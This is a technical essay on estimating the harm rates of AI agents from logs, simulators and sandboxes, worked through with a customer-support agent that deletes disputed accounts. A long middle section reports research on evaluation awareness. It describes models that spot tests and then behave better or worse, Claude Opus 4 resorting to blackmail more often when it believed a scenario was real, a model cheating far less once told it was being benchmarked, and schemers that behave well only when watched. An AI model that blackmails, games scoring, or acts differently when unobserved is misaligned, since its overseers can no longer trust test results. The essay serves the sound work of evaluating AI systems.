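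The experiments covered four benchmarks, including online shopping and household tasks in a text-based world. For each agent, the researchers made five versions that took random actions at different rates, from 0% to 100% of the time. The simulator had to rank these versions using only runs by other agents. Its average rank correlation with the true order was 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. The best of the older methods, a form of importance weighting, averaged 0.48.

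This evidence is weaker than it seems. Most of the correlations come from only five versions of one agent, and one of the 95% intervals runs from −0.91 to 1.00. Most of the order was also fairly easy to guess without a simulator, since an agent usually does worse the more often it acts at random. The paper measures only the rankings, so it doesn't show whether the simulator could estimate a harm rate.

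The method's mathematics also has a problem. The simulator steers its predictions towards situations that lead to actions the new agent is likely to take, which a real website would not do. The formula for this multiplies by the new agent's probabilities but leaves out the division by the old agent's probabilities that importance weighting requires. The steered distribution therefore doesn't generally match the new agent's real runs, although the paper says it matches them exactly if the model of the logs is perfect. In the earlier example, the old agent grants refunds in 10% of complaints and the new one in 30%. Refunds get a weight of 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 and other outcomes 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so the formula puts the refund rate at 0.03 / 0.66 ≈ 4.5% instead of 30%. In the simulation, the agent picks its own actions, so the error affects only the predicted observations. Steering still improved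 the rankings, raising the correlation on the shopping benchmark from 0.30 to 0.90.

Fixing the formula would not help with actions missing from the logs. A simulator learns by reducing its prediction error on logged steps, so a step that never occurs in the logs has no effect on that error. Suppose two simulators are identical except that one treats every deletion of a disputed account as harmless and the other treats it as harmful. Both fit the old support agent's 100,000 sessions equally well, because those sessions contain no such deletions. The first gives the new agent a harm rate of 0 and the second a rate of 0.002, the two ends of the worst-case interval. Each simulator still produces a single number, which makes the gap in the logs harder to notice.

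For the support agent, that number will probably be too low, because every deletion in the old agent's logs was harmless. The paper's method is designed to keep its predictions close to the logs. This makes sense for familiar actions, but it biases predictions of what follows an unfamiliar action towards the harmless outcomes in the logs. The experiments did not cover agents whose behaviour was completely outside the logs.

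A general language model may guess better because its training data probably included accounts of similar disputes. But general knowledge can mislead it about a particular system. Liu and colleagues asked models to predict what happens when someone returns a piece of equipment, and four models gave the equipment the same plausible status, which the code did not contain.

The company can look for the gap by checking how often the agent takes actions in the simulation that are missing from the logs. For sessions with such actions, it can report the worst-case interval instead of the simulator's prediction. It could also add forced deletions from a sandbox to the simulator's training data, but the simulator would then leave out whatever the sandbox leaves out.

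### Oversampling rare situations

In a simulation, testers can make a rare situation as common as they like. Disputes make up 1% of the support company's sessions, so if the simulation matched that rate, most sessions would provide no information about disputes. The company can instead make half of the simulated sessions disputes and correct for this afterwards with importance weights, applied to situations instead of actions. Each disputed session then counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of a session, and each of the others as 0.99/0.5 = 1.98.

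To estimate the harm rate of 0.001 to within 0.0001, the company would have to simulate about 384,000 sessions in their natural mix. If half the sessions are disputes, about 7,300 are enough, because harmful sessions are 50 times as common and each has a much smaller effect on the estimate. The reduction is larger for rarer situations. If a situation occurred in one of every million sessions and led to harm in the same share of cases as disputes do, the company would need only about 1/500,000 as many sessions. Engineers use the same method to test self-driving cars in simulation, because almost all ordinary driving is uneventful.

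The correction works only if the company knows how often the situation occurs in real sessions. If disputes make up 2% of real sessions and the company assumes 1%, its estimate will be half the true harm rate. The old record is accurate enough for disputes, because 1,000 cases in 100,000 sessions give their share to within about 6% of its true value. Oversampling saves the most work on rarer situations, but their frequency is also the least certain. If a situation appears only three times in the record, its true frequency could be anywhere from about a fifth of the recorded one to three times as high.

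The company's estimate also depends on the mix of disputes it simulates. Suppose that thieves have hijacked 20% of disputed accounts, and that deletion does harm in 90% of these cases and 40% of the others, so half of all deletions do harm. If testers find hijackings more interesting and write them into half of the simulated disputes, the simulated share of harmful deletions rises to 65% and the estimated harm rate to 0.0013. The company can correct this by weighting each kind of dispute by its real frequency, if it knows that frequency.

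Even an accurate frequency from the old record may not hold for the new agent. Thieves may learn that the agent sometimes deletes accounts on request, which would make disputes more common.

Oversampling reduces only the random error in the estimate. If the simulator makes 10% of deletions harmful when the true figure is 50%, the 7,300 sessions will give a harm rate of about 0.0002 ± 0.00005. The margin of error is small and the agent appears to be well within its limit, but the estimate is only a fifth of the true rate.

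## Whether the agent makes the same choices when tested

Sandboxes and simulations can also provide the other number in the running example, the 20% of disputed accounts that the new agent would delete. The agent chooses its own actions there, but it may choose differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Evaluation awareness means this recognition and any change in behaviour that follows.

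### Recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it

Researchers can ask a model whether a run is a test or real use, search its reasoning and replies for unprompted remarks about being tested, or compare its behaviour when it does and doesn't suspect a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) argues for keeping these measurements separate, because one can be high while the others are low. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that a correct answer to a direct question does not show that the model recognised the test while working on the task. A model may also mention the possibility of a test and then act as if the situation were real, or act on a suspicion that it never writes down.

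Only a change in behaviour makes the test result wrong. Let p be the share of runs in which the agent suspects a test, and d the rate at which it deletes disputed accounts. If the agent behaves the same way on the same belief in both settings, then

d(test) − d(real) = [p(test) − p(real)] × [d(suspicious) − d(unsuspicious)].

The error is zero if either bracket is zero. Suppose the support agent suspects a test in 90% of sandbox runs and never in real service, and deletes 20% of disputed accounts when it doesn't suspect a test but 4% when it does. The deletion rate in the sandbox is then 5.6%. Even if the company assumes that every deletion does harm, its upper bound on the harm rate is 0.01 × 0.056 = 0.00056, so it would certify this agent however harmful its deletions were. If suspicion instead raised the deletion rate to 30%, the sandbox rate would be 29%. With half of the deletions doing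 harm, the estimated harm rate would be 0.00145, and the company would reject an agent that meets the limit.

### How easily models recognise tests

Williams and colleagues, who used replayed conversations to forecast the misbehaviour of new OpenAI models, also measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2. They had a separate copy of the model read each run and classify it as a test or real use. Other automatic monitors searched the model's reasoning for statements that someone was evaluating its alignment, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about oversight or grading. They compared real conversations, replayed ones, and traditional tests of capability and of alignment, some of which gave the model a chance to cheat or deceive.

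| Measurement | Real traffic | Replayed traffic | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | at least 98.9% | at least 98.9% |
| Mentions an alignment evaluation unprompted | 0.018% | within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic | 1.2–26.8% | none found |
| Reasons about oversight or grading | 0.12% | within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic | 62–76% | 0.84% or more |

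The model seems to have recognised most of the tests from obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations that it mistook for tests mostly came from users who were trying out its abilities or wanted help with schoolwork. Recognising an exam question is weak evidence about whether a model will behave differently when it could delete something. But the monitors also judged that reasoning about evaluation or oversight influenced the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in replays.

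Replay does well here because real users wrote the conversations. It keeps this advantage over a staged test only if the rest of the run is realistic too. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a warning from OpenAI that inconsistent responses from simulated tools can reveal to a model that it is being tested, even in a replay of real conversations. Stronger models notice such inconsistencies more easily, so newer models may recognize an environment as artificial even if earlier ones did not.

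Unprompted remarks about being tested have become more common in some recent models. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 made them in 10% to 15% of runs in behavioural audits, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models. Anthropic reports a significantly higher rate for Claude Sonnet 5 than for earlier models.

A low rate is hard to interpret, because it may only mean that the model does not write its suspicions down. The LessWrong post mentions that Anthropic's Mythos model behaved as if it recognised a test but did not mention this in its reasoning. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no unprompted remarks about being tested from most of the open models it surveyed, even in scenarios about blackmail and similar misconduct. For models like these, researchers look for signs of awareness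 in the model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) warns that these measurements can also mislead, since they may pick up the format of a prompt instead of its purpose.

### A dangerous opportunity is itself a clue

Testers can remove exam-style wording and make simulated tools more consistent. They can't easily disguise a situation that is suspicious in itself.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, working at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They tested whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. A language model played the user and generated the tools' responses. To make the runs realistic, they copied the tools and request patterns of Anthropic's Claude Code.

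They then separated two ways a model might recognise a test, by its surroundings or by its task. They summarised the tasks from real sessions in which the Institute's staff had used Claude Code, then ran the same tasks in their simulation. When shown a real and a simulated run side by side, most of the models picked out the simulated one less than half the time. The best, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, so on ordinary tasks the surroundings provided little evidence that a run was simulated.

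The sabotage scenarios used the same simulated surroundings, but the models could still tell them from real sessions. In their explanations, the models often cited the higher stakes and more sensitive situation. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* similarly found that open models' awareness of being evaluated depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the scenario looked.

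This is a serious problem when testing for dangerous actions. A company builds a sandbox because its records contain no cases in which an agent took the action, and often few in which an agent could have. Because unguarded chances to do serious damage are so rare, a capable agent may find one improbable, however realistic the screens, files and tool responses are.

The support agent is easier to test realistically than the research assistant. Disputes make up 1% of its real sessions, so the company can copy real ones, including the customers' own words. But suppose the new agent also has a tool that no earlier agent had, which wipes all of a business customer's accounts. The company would have to invent any test in which the agent could misuse this tool, and the agent might well suspect that the situation was invented.

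Souly and colleagues reply that a test can still be valid when the task itself makes the model suspicious, because the same task would probably make it just as suspicious in real use. In that case, p(test) would equal p(real) in the formula above, and the error would disappear. For example, an agent that refrains from wiping a customer's accounts because the opportunity looks staged would also refrain when the opportunity was real.

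The reply is sound as long as the tasks match, but they may not keep matching. A model today can reasonably doubt that an AI company has put it in charge of sensitive safety research. Once such work is routine, real opportunities will arouse less suspicion, and results from older tests may become too favourable. Real situations also give an agent more to check. An agent that has worked with the same customer's files for weeks has more reason to think they are genuine than one that has just been placed in a copy.

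Equal average suspicion in tests and real use also does not rule out rare exceptions. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models they tested, but note that a model might sabotage research only when highly confident it would not be caught. If one real case in 50 produces that confidence and the company's tests never do, the tests will not show what the agent does in those cases.

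Their results also show how much the rate of unprompted remarks depends on how researchers count them. Across the scenarios, the Opus 4.5 preview mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 26.5% and 36.3%, well above the rate in the audits mentioned earlier. GPT-5 scored zero, but the researchers could not see its reasoning. The language model running the simulation could also rewind a conversation when the tested model became suspicious, and try again. If testers keep only the final attempt, they select runs in which the model expressed no suspicion, though it may still have been suspicious in some of them.

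### Evidence that suspicion makes models behave better

The best-known early evidence comes from Anthropic's 2025 experiments on what it called agentic misalignment. In one scenario, an agent reading a company's email could use blackmail to prevent an imminent action against the agent. Anthropic reported, in an account reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), that models from every major developer tested showed at least some willingness to behave this way. It also found that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail much more often in runs where it wrote that the scenario was real than in runs where it wrote that the scenario was a test.

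That comparison cannot show that the belief caused the difference, because nobody assigned the beliefs at random. A model already inclined towards blackmail might spend less of its reasoning on whether the situation was genuine. Even so, Anthropic later chose not to publish full results of these tests for Claude Haiku 4.5. In its explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), Anthropic said that the model had often recognised the scenarios as tests, so it did not trust the model's behaviour there to represent what it would do in a real emergency. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator later declined to give a verdict on another frontier model's alignment for the same reason.

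Researchers can test whether suspicion causes the difference by suppressing it. They use a technique called steering, which involves identifying a pattern of internal activity that accompanies a concept, then weakening or strengthening that pattern while the model runs. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic weakened patterns associated with fake or suspicious content, the model talked less about being tested and misbehaved more.

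The effect was smaller in Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's system card, as quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperating with harmful instructions and misuse, and limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic suggests that the tests may understate how often the model would assist misuse in deployment. Alternatively, it suggests that the model may detect misuse partly by checking whether a request is staged, and would do the same with real requests, in which case steering would remove a defence that works in deployment. The support agent might likewise use the same internal patterns to recognise a test and a thief's invented story, so suppressing them could raise its deletion rate above what it would be in deployment.

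A simpler experiment is to tell the model that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports trying this in November 2026 with Anthropic's newest models, in an environment built to tempt agents into cheating. When a line was added saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%.

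If a company measured Fable 5.2's cheating rate with that line in place, it would underestimate the rate without the line, which is almost five times as high. This result comes from a single environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative. Across a larger set of environments designed to tempt agents to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and the next-best model about 30%. But when peralice gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary programming task whose scoring happened to have a flaw, the model exploited it. A low cheating rate in environments built to tempt agents may therefore not carry over to tasks with accidental flaws.

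Models also respond to being told that someone is watching. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* reports an experiment by Manodeep Ray, Vivek Srivastava and colleagues in which ten models faced everyday dilemmas, each with a rule that required it to set aside a value such as sympathy. The models followed the rule more often when told that their answers might be monitored than when told they would not be. The average gap ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points across models and also varied with the value at stake. Developers therefore can't apply a correction factor from one model or kind of task to another.

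### Evidence that tests make models look worse

A model being tested is watched, which gives it a reason to behave well, but its actions have no real consequences, which could make it less careful. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that models may comply more readily with harmful requests if there appear to be no real consequences. Its experiments steered open models towards or away from awareness of being tested. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, the effects differed between models in both direction and size.

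The clearest recent case of a test that was too pessimistic comes from OpenAI. Infobae describes a study published in November 2026 by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in comparable real Codex sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, the models mentioned in their reasoning that they were being evaluated, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real sessions.

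According to Hsu and Arnesen, success depended on what the models thought the test was for. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, 61.3% of attempts succeeded. The rate was only 22.8% when the model thought the test was about resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the material an agent reads. This is presumably because a model that mistakes a warning for a planted instruction has a reason to ignore it. The study is limited because the real sessions only roughly matched the test cases and the models' guesses were not assigned at random.

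*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) studied how the open model Qwen3-32B responded to a set of safety prompts. When the model reasoned that a prompt was testing its ability to follow instructions, it complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it reasoned that the prompt was testing its limits. The researchers then took runs with no mention of a test and inserted a sentence expressing one idea or the other. Ten of the 11 sentences shifted compliance in the expected direction. How often a model suspects a test is therefore a poor measure of the resulting error, because testers could halve that rate without changing the kind of suspicion that affects safety.

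The support agent could go wrong in the same way. If it thinks the company is testing whether it can resolve disputes without help, it may delete more accounts than it would in real service. If it thinks the company is testing how cautious it is, it may delete fewer.

### How closely detection and behaviour are linked

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, looked for a general connection in 37 open models. They first measured how well each model could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, and 24 did better than chance. The best model ranked a test transcript above a real one 71% of the time, compared with 82% for people. Much of this ability depended on the transcripts' format. When they varied format and purpose independently in a second set of prompts, several models that had done well fell to about chance.

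They also tested how 35 of the models responded to harmful requests framed in different ways. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. Compliance fell both when the models were told that a grader would assess the response (to 13.2%) and when they were told that the situation was real (to 12.2%). Calling the situation hypothetical made almost no difference on average, but it raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points.

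In another experiment, the size of the framing effect depended on which behaviour researchers counted. When they presented tasks to a small reasoning model as hypothetical instead of real, its firm refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7%. But harmful compliance barely changed, from 11.2% to 11.4%, because most of the lost refusals became ambiguous answers.

Nayan and colleagues compared the models' scores across their experiments. Only one of 15 correlations was statistically significant, so a model's ability to recognise tests generally did little to predict its other results. The exception was strong (−0.79). Models that were better at recognising tests were less able to resist changes in framing, which is the connection that would distort a safety test. All the models were also fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters, so the study is only weak evidence that awareness does not matter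 in larger models. It is good evidence against using a single awareness score to judge a test.

### Misbehaviour for the researchers' benefit

*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (Baek, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes another reason tests might exaggerate danger. Researchers often interpret misbehaviour in tests as scheming, meaning that the model hides goals of its own and pursues them when it thinks nobody is looking. Baek and colleagues argue that some models may instead be giving safety researchers the striking results they seem to want. If so, the same model might not misbehave for an ordinary customer.

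Their argument begins with models told they are in real use. These models still said yes 15% to 55% of the time when asked whether they were being evaluated. Prompts written in the style of an AI researcher raised the rate by 13 to 27 percentage points compared with ordinary prompts. The argument is that a scheming model should behave well if it suspects a test, yet models misbehave under such instructions.

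This does not rule out scheming. At those rates, the models accepted that the situation was real in 45% to 85% of cases, and the misbehaviour could come from those cases. Baek and colleagues also acknowledge that a sophisticated schemer might notice signs of a test and misbehave anyway if it considered them unreliable.

They also had an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, process responses that a model had written with or without monitoring. Internal features connected with ratings were 75% more active in the monitored condition, while features connected with getting caught were only 7% more active. This fits a model concerned with pleasing its evaluators, but the researchers conclude that current methods cannot distinguish the two explanations mechanistically. The motive matters even to a company that only wants to know its agent's deletion rate, because a schemer would delete more accounts in real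 service than in the test, while a performer would delete fewer.

### Checking a staged test against real cases

Where real cases exist, the company can detect an error in the sandbox results without first knowing the agent's motive. It can present the same 1,000 disputes to the new agent twice, in a shadow run and as copies in the sandbox, and compare how often the agent proposes a deletion as its first action. If it does so 200 times in the shadow run and 56 times in the sandbox, chance cannot explain the gap. The cause could be evaluation awareness or a fault in the copy. To help distinguish them, the company could add a line about testing to a random half of the sandbox runs, as in peralice's experiment. If the line changed the deletion rate, the agent's choices would depend on whether it thinks it is being tested. If the rate stayed the same, the agent might still have recognised the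 test without being told.

The comparison covers only the first action because the shadow run has to stop there. It can't be made at all for the tool that wipes a business customer's accounts, because there are no real cases to set against the staged ones.

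## Whether the consequences are the same in the real world

An agent can make the same choices in a test as in real service and still get different results. In the simulator, for example, only 10% of deletions did harm, compared with half in real service. To use such a test, the company needs to know that the consequences in the test match the real ones, or how much they differ.

### When a result carries over

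For a task with one step, the harm rate is

Σ p(s) · π(a|s) · c(s,a)

where p(s) is how common situation s is in real service, π(a|s) is the probability that the new agent takes action a in it, and c(s,a) is the probability that the action then does harm. Of these, c is the part that comes from the sandbox. The result transfers, meaning that it also holds in real deployment, if c is the same in the sandbox as in real service for everything the new agent does. The sandbox may be wrong about actions the agent never takes. It may also contain far too many disputes, because the company weights the results by the real frequencies.

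Longer tasks have a stricter condition, because the agent reacts to what happens along the way. The whole distribution of what comes next has to match:

P_test(s′|s,a) = P_real(s′|s,a)

where s′ is the next situation. The support agent that deletes 5% of disputed accounts immediately and asks a security question in another 30% deletes 20% in all, because half of the real customers answer correctly. If 90% of simulated customers answer correctly, it will delete 32%, and the estimated harm rate will be 0.0016 instead of 0.001. A wrong answer rate does no harm in itself, but it changes what the agent does next.

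### Four places where a test can differ

In *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) classify the differences between a test and reality using a scheme from robotics, where researchers have long trained robots in simulators. A test can differ from reality in what the agent observes, which actions it can take, what happens after an action (the transition) and how the outcome is scored (the reward). The table applies this scheme to the support agent.

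| Part | In the test | In real service |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Customers write clear English | Customers make typos or write in other languages |
| Action | One tool closes accounts | Several tools have similar names, and one only suspends the account |
| Transition | The tool replies at once and always works | The tool times out after erasing half of the data |
| Reward | A closed case counts as a success | Delays and fees also matter, and so does the owner's loss |

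Robots provide examples of the first and last rows. In standard tests, robots often grasp objects successfully more than 95% of the time, according to *Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). When the researchers counted a grasp only if the robot held the right part of the object, the best controller succeeded 80% of the time. Under severe changes in lighting, its success rate fell to 15%.

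For language-model agents, the best-measured difference is in what they observe. Liu and colleagues report error rates from a study in which models did the same kind of tool-calling tasks in four languages.

| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 25.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 14.0% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 31.0% |
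| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5% | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.0% |
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0% | 40.5% | 24.5% | 19.0% |

The models often interpreted the request correctly and picked the right tool, but entered a value in the customer's language where the tool expected English. GPT-5 had the second-highest error rate in English and the lowest in Chinese, so an English test would not even have ranked the models correctly for Chinese-speaking customers.

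Such errors can make a test too pessimistic or too optimistic. If the real delete function rejects a Chinese account name, the deletion fails and does no harm. If the function instead deletes another account with a similar name, it harms someone outside the dispute.

The gap, which Liu and colleagues define as an agent's score in the simulation minus its score in reality, also depends on the agent. The old support agent never deletes a disputed account, so it could score the same in both places even if the simulated delete function were completely wrong. The company would learn nothing about the new agent from those matching scores.

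One remedy from robotics is to vary the test by adding typos, misleading tool names, timeouts and hidden fees. This shows whether an agent can cope with such problems. As with oversampled disputes, though, the company can estimate a realistic harm rate from the results only if it knows how common these problems are in real service.

### How small errors add up

A simulator with small errors at each step can be badly wrong about a whole run. A standard measure of such errors is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose that at each of T steps, the simulated result differs from the real one by at most ε in total variation.

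Start with a run in which every step is simulated, and replace the simulated steps with real ones, one at a time from the beginning. Each replacement changes the distribution of one result by at most ε, so it changes the probability that the run ends in harm by at most ε. After T replacements, the whole run is real. Therefore

|simulated harm rate − real harm rate| ≤ Tε.

With 50 steps and an error ε of 1% per step, the two harm rates could differ by up to 50 percentage points. Even if the simulation shows no harm at all, the company needs 50ε < 0.001, or ε below 0.00002, to certify a limit of 1 harm per 1,000 sessions this way.

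Establishing such a small error would take a lot of testing. If each call has only one correct reply, the company can compare simulated replies with real ones, and about 150,000 calls without a mismatch would bring the 95% upper bound on the error down to 0.00002. The Lark simulator that Wang and colleagues built from test accounts was wrong about the success or failure of 3 calls in 50. At an error of 6% per step, the bound for a 50-step run is 3, which is uninformative because a harm rate can't exceed 1.

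The bound assumes that every error pushes the run in the same direction and decides whether it ends in harm. Most errors, such as a wrong timestamp, do neither. The company can also get a much better bound by counting only the inexact steps, and only as often as the agent reaches them. Suppose a sandbox reproduces everything exactly except what happens after the agent deletes a disputed account. The new agent does this in 0.2% of sessions, so the company's estimate of the harm rate can be off by at most 0.002ε. If the company knows the probability of harm after a deletion to within 10 percentage points, its estimate is within 0.0002 of the truth. If it knows nothing about that probability, ε is 1 and the result is the worst-case interval, from 0 to 0.002.

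This is a strong argument for running real software wherever possible and simulating only the rest. The company then has to measure one error instead of 50, although that error is in the step that matters most.

### Reweighting simulated results

If a company knows how a simulator is wrong, it can correct for it. Katdare, Liu and Driggs Campbell (2021), in *Off Environment Evaluation Using Convex Risk Minimization*, use importance weights, but apply them to what follows an action instead of to the action itself. The weight of a result is

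ζ(s′|s,a) = P_real(s′|s,a) / P_sim(s′|s,a).

In the earlier example, half of all real deletions lead to a complaint, but only 10% of simulated ones do. Each simulated complaint gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each simulated deletion without a complaint gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Among 1,000 simulated deletions, the 100 complaints then count as 500, which matches the real rate of half.

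Nobody knows these probabilities in advance, so the method estimates the ratio from samples of real and simulated steps. Suppose the company has 1,000 steps of each kind. The real sample contains 10 deletions, 5 of them followed by a complaint. The simulated sample contains 200 deletions, 20 of them followed by a complaint.

1. The company compares how often the full sequence of situation, action and result occurs. Deletions followed by complaints are 5/20 = 0.25 times as common in the real sample.
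2. It compares how often the situation and action occur, whatever the result. Deletions are 10/200 = 0.05 times as common in the real sample.
3. It divides the first ratio by the second, which gives 0.25/0.05 = 5.

The division corrects for one sample having more deletions than the other, so the real data can come from a different agent. Real situations rarely repeat exactly, so Katdare and colleagues train neural networks to estimate the two ratios instead of counting. They then run the new agent in the simulator and multiply together the ratios for all the steps in each run, as off-policy evaluation multiplies the weights of actions.

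The method has its own coverage condition, which is that every result that can happen in reality must sometimes happen in the simulator. For example, if the simulator never produces a complaint, there is no simulated complaint to count five times.

It also needs a lot of data and works best on short runs. The error in the estimated ratios shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so the company would need 16 times as much data to halve that error. The proven upper limit on the final error grows exponentially with the length of the run. If every ratio is 2% too high, the weight of a 50-step run is about 2.7 times what it should be.

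Katdare and colleagues report that the method approximated an agent's performance in a grid world, a pole-balancing task, a simulated robot arm and a real arm with seven joints. In the first three, a second simulator stood in for the real world. In the grid world, for example, the agent strayed from its chosen direction 30% of the time in one version and 10% in the other. Using a second simulator makes the method's answer easy to check, but two versions of one program are likely to differ in fewer ways than a simulated customer and a real one.

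### Adding the difference from paired trials

A simpler correction ignores the individual steps and looks only at the final outcome. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, call their version SureSim. The operator draws a small random sample of real situations and runs the agent in each of them twice, once in reality and once in a simulated copy. The operator also runs a large number of additional simulations. The estimate is

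(1/N) Σ f(xⱼ) + (1/n) Σ [yᵢ − f(xᵢ)]

where N is the number of additional simulations, n the number of pairs, f(x) the simulated outcome in situation x and y the real one. The first part is the simulated average. The second is the average real-minus-simulated difference, which corrects the first. On average the estimate is right however bad the simulator is, because any error in f appears in both parts with opposite signs and cancels out.

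Suppose that 10,000 simulations have a harm rate of 2.0%, and that 200 real trials have a harm rate 0.5 percentage points higher than their simulated copies. Adding this difference gives a corrected estimate of 2.5%. Its margin of error depends on how many of the 200 pairs had different outcomes. In all three rows of the table, 5 of the real trials and 4 of the simulated copies ended in harm.

| Harm in both | Harm only in reality | Harm only in simulation | 95% margin with 10,000 simulations | 95% margin with unlimited simulations |
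|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 pairs | 1 pair | 0 pairs | ±1.0 points | ±1.0 points |
| 2 pairs | 3 pairs | 2 pairs | ±2.2 points | ±2.2 points |
| 0 pairs | 5 pairs | 4 pairs | ±3.0 points | ±2.9 points |

The 10,000 simulations by themselves contribute a margin of less than 0.3 points, so nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 200 pairs. More simulations make almost no difference. The 200 real trials alone, without any simulation, would give 2.5% ± 2.2 points. Simulation therefore helps in the first row, makes no difference in the second and does damage in the third. (These margins use the usual normal approximation, which is rough for so few harms. SureSim uses intervals that are valid at any sample size.)

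The simulator helps only if it predicts which situations end in harm. In the third row, it gets the overall rate nearly right but every case wrong, so subtracting its predictions only adds noise.

The robot experiments show the same thing. Badithela and colleagues had a robot arm pick up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and built a simulated copy of each from a single photograph. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1, with partial credit, and used 60 paired trials at a time. For a controller trained on one task, real and simulated scores correlated at 0.72. Adding 700 simulations narrowed the 90% interval from 0.187 to 0.16, which reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25%. For a general-purpose controller, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was just over 20%, and simulations beyond the first 500 didn't help further.

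In another test, the general-purpose controller started only from the three of its four positions where it usually succeeded. The simulator could not predict the small differences that remained, and the correlation fell to about −0.05. Adding simulation then gave no benefit over using real trials alone.

That case is the most like a safety test. If an agent nearly always behaves safely, a simulator is useful only if it predicts the rare exceptions. The savings also depend on the simulated situations coming from the same population as the real ones. The additional simulated objects came from a separate collection, so the researchers had to treat their 120 real objects as representative and remove simulated ones of a different kind.

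Later versions of the method give the simulation less weight when it agrees poorly with reality, to keep it from making the estimate worse. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this protection is guaranteed only for large samples, because the analyst has to estimate the right weight from the same few pairs. For normally distributed data, the method beats real trials alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.35 for 10 pairs and 0.07 for 200. The paper also finds that the simplest implementation tends to report intervals that are too narrow.

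For the support agent, the number of pairs is a much larger obstacle than the weight. Even if the simulation showed no harm and no pair disagreed, the company would need about 3,000 pairs to conclude with 95% confidence that the real harm rate was below 0.001. A canary release without any simulation needs the same number of harm-free sessions.

### Correcting with old records

A company with plenty of logged runs might hope to use them in place of new trials. *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to do this. One gives an interval for a given starting situation, such as a certain type of dispute. It pairs logged runs with simulated runs that start the same way, reweights them to represent the new agent, and finds a range that covers most of the differences between paired runs. It then adds this range to the simulated estimate.

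The other method estimates the average over all starting situations:

1. The analyst splits the log in half and trains a simulator on the first half.
2. The new agent acts in the simulator many times, which gives a simulated average.
3. For each run in the second half, the analyst takes the real outcome, multiplied by the usual importance weight, and subtracts the average simulated outcome from the same starting situation.
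4. The average of these differences corrects the simulated average.
5. The analyst repeats the procedure with the halves swapped and averages the two results.

The formula is nearly the same as SureSim's, but it uses the reweighted outcomes of the old agent in place of real trials of the new one. Mandyam and colleagues tested both methods on simulated inventory management, robot control and sepsis treatment, and on real hospital records. The intervals contained the right answer about as often as they should, and were at least as narrow as those from real data alone.

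Their proofs assume that the old and new policies share common support, which is the coverage condition. Without it, the correction can make a good simulator's estimate worse. Suppose the company has a perfect simulator, which gives the new support agent's true harm rate of 0.001. No session in the log ended in harm, so the reweighted real outcomes average zero. The measured difference is 0 − 0.001 = −0.001, and adding it to the simulator's estimate gives zero, the same wrong answer that the log gives by itself.

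### The corrections need the missing trials

All of these methods use real examples to learn how the simulator is wrong, but the company lacks real examples of dangerous actions. A random sample of 200 real sessions would contain about two disputed accounts, and there is a 67% chance that the new agent would delete none of the disputed accounts in the sample. In that case, the company would measure a difference of zero for deletions without having observed a deletion.

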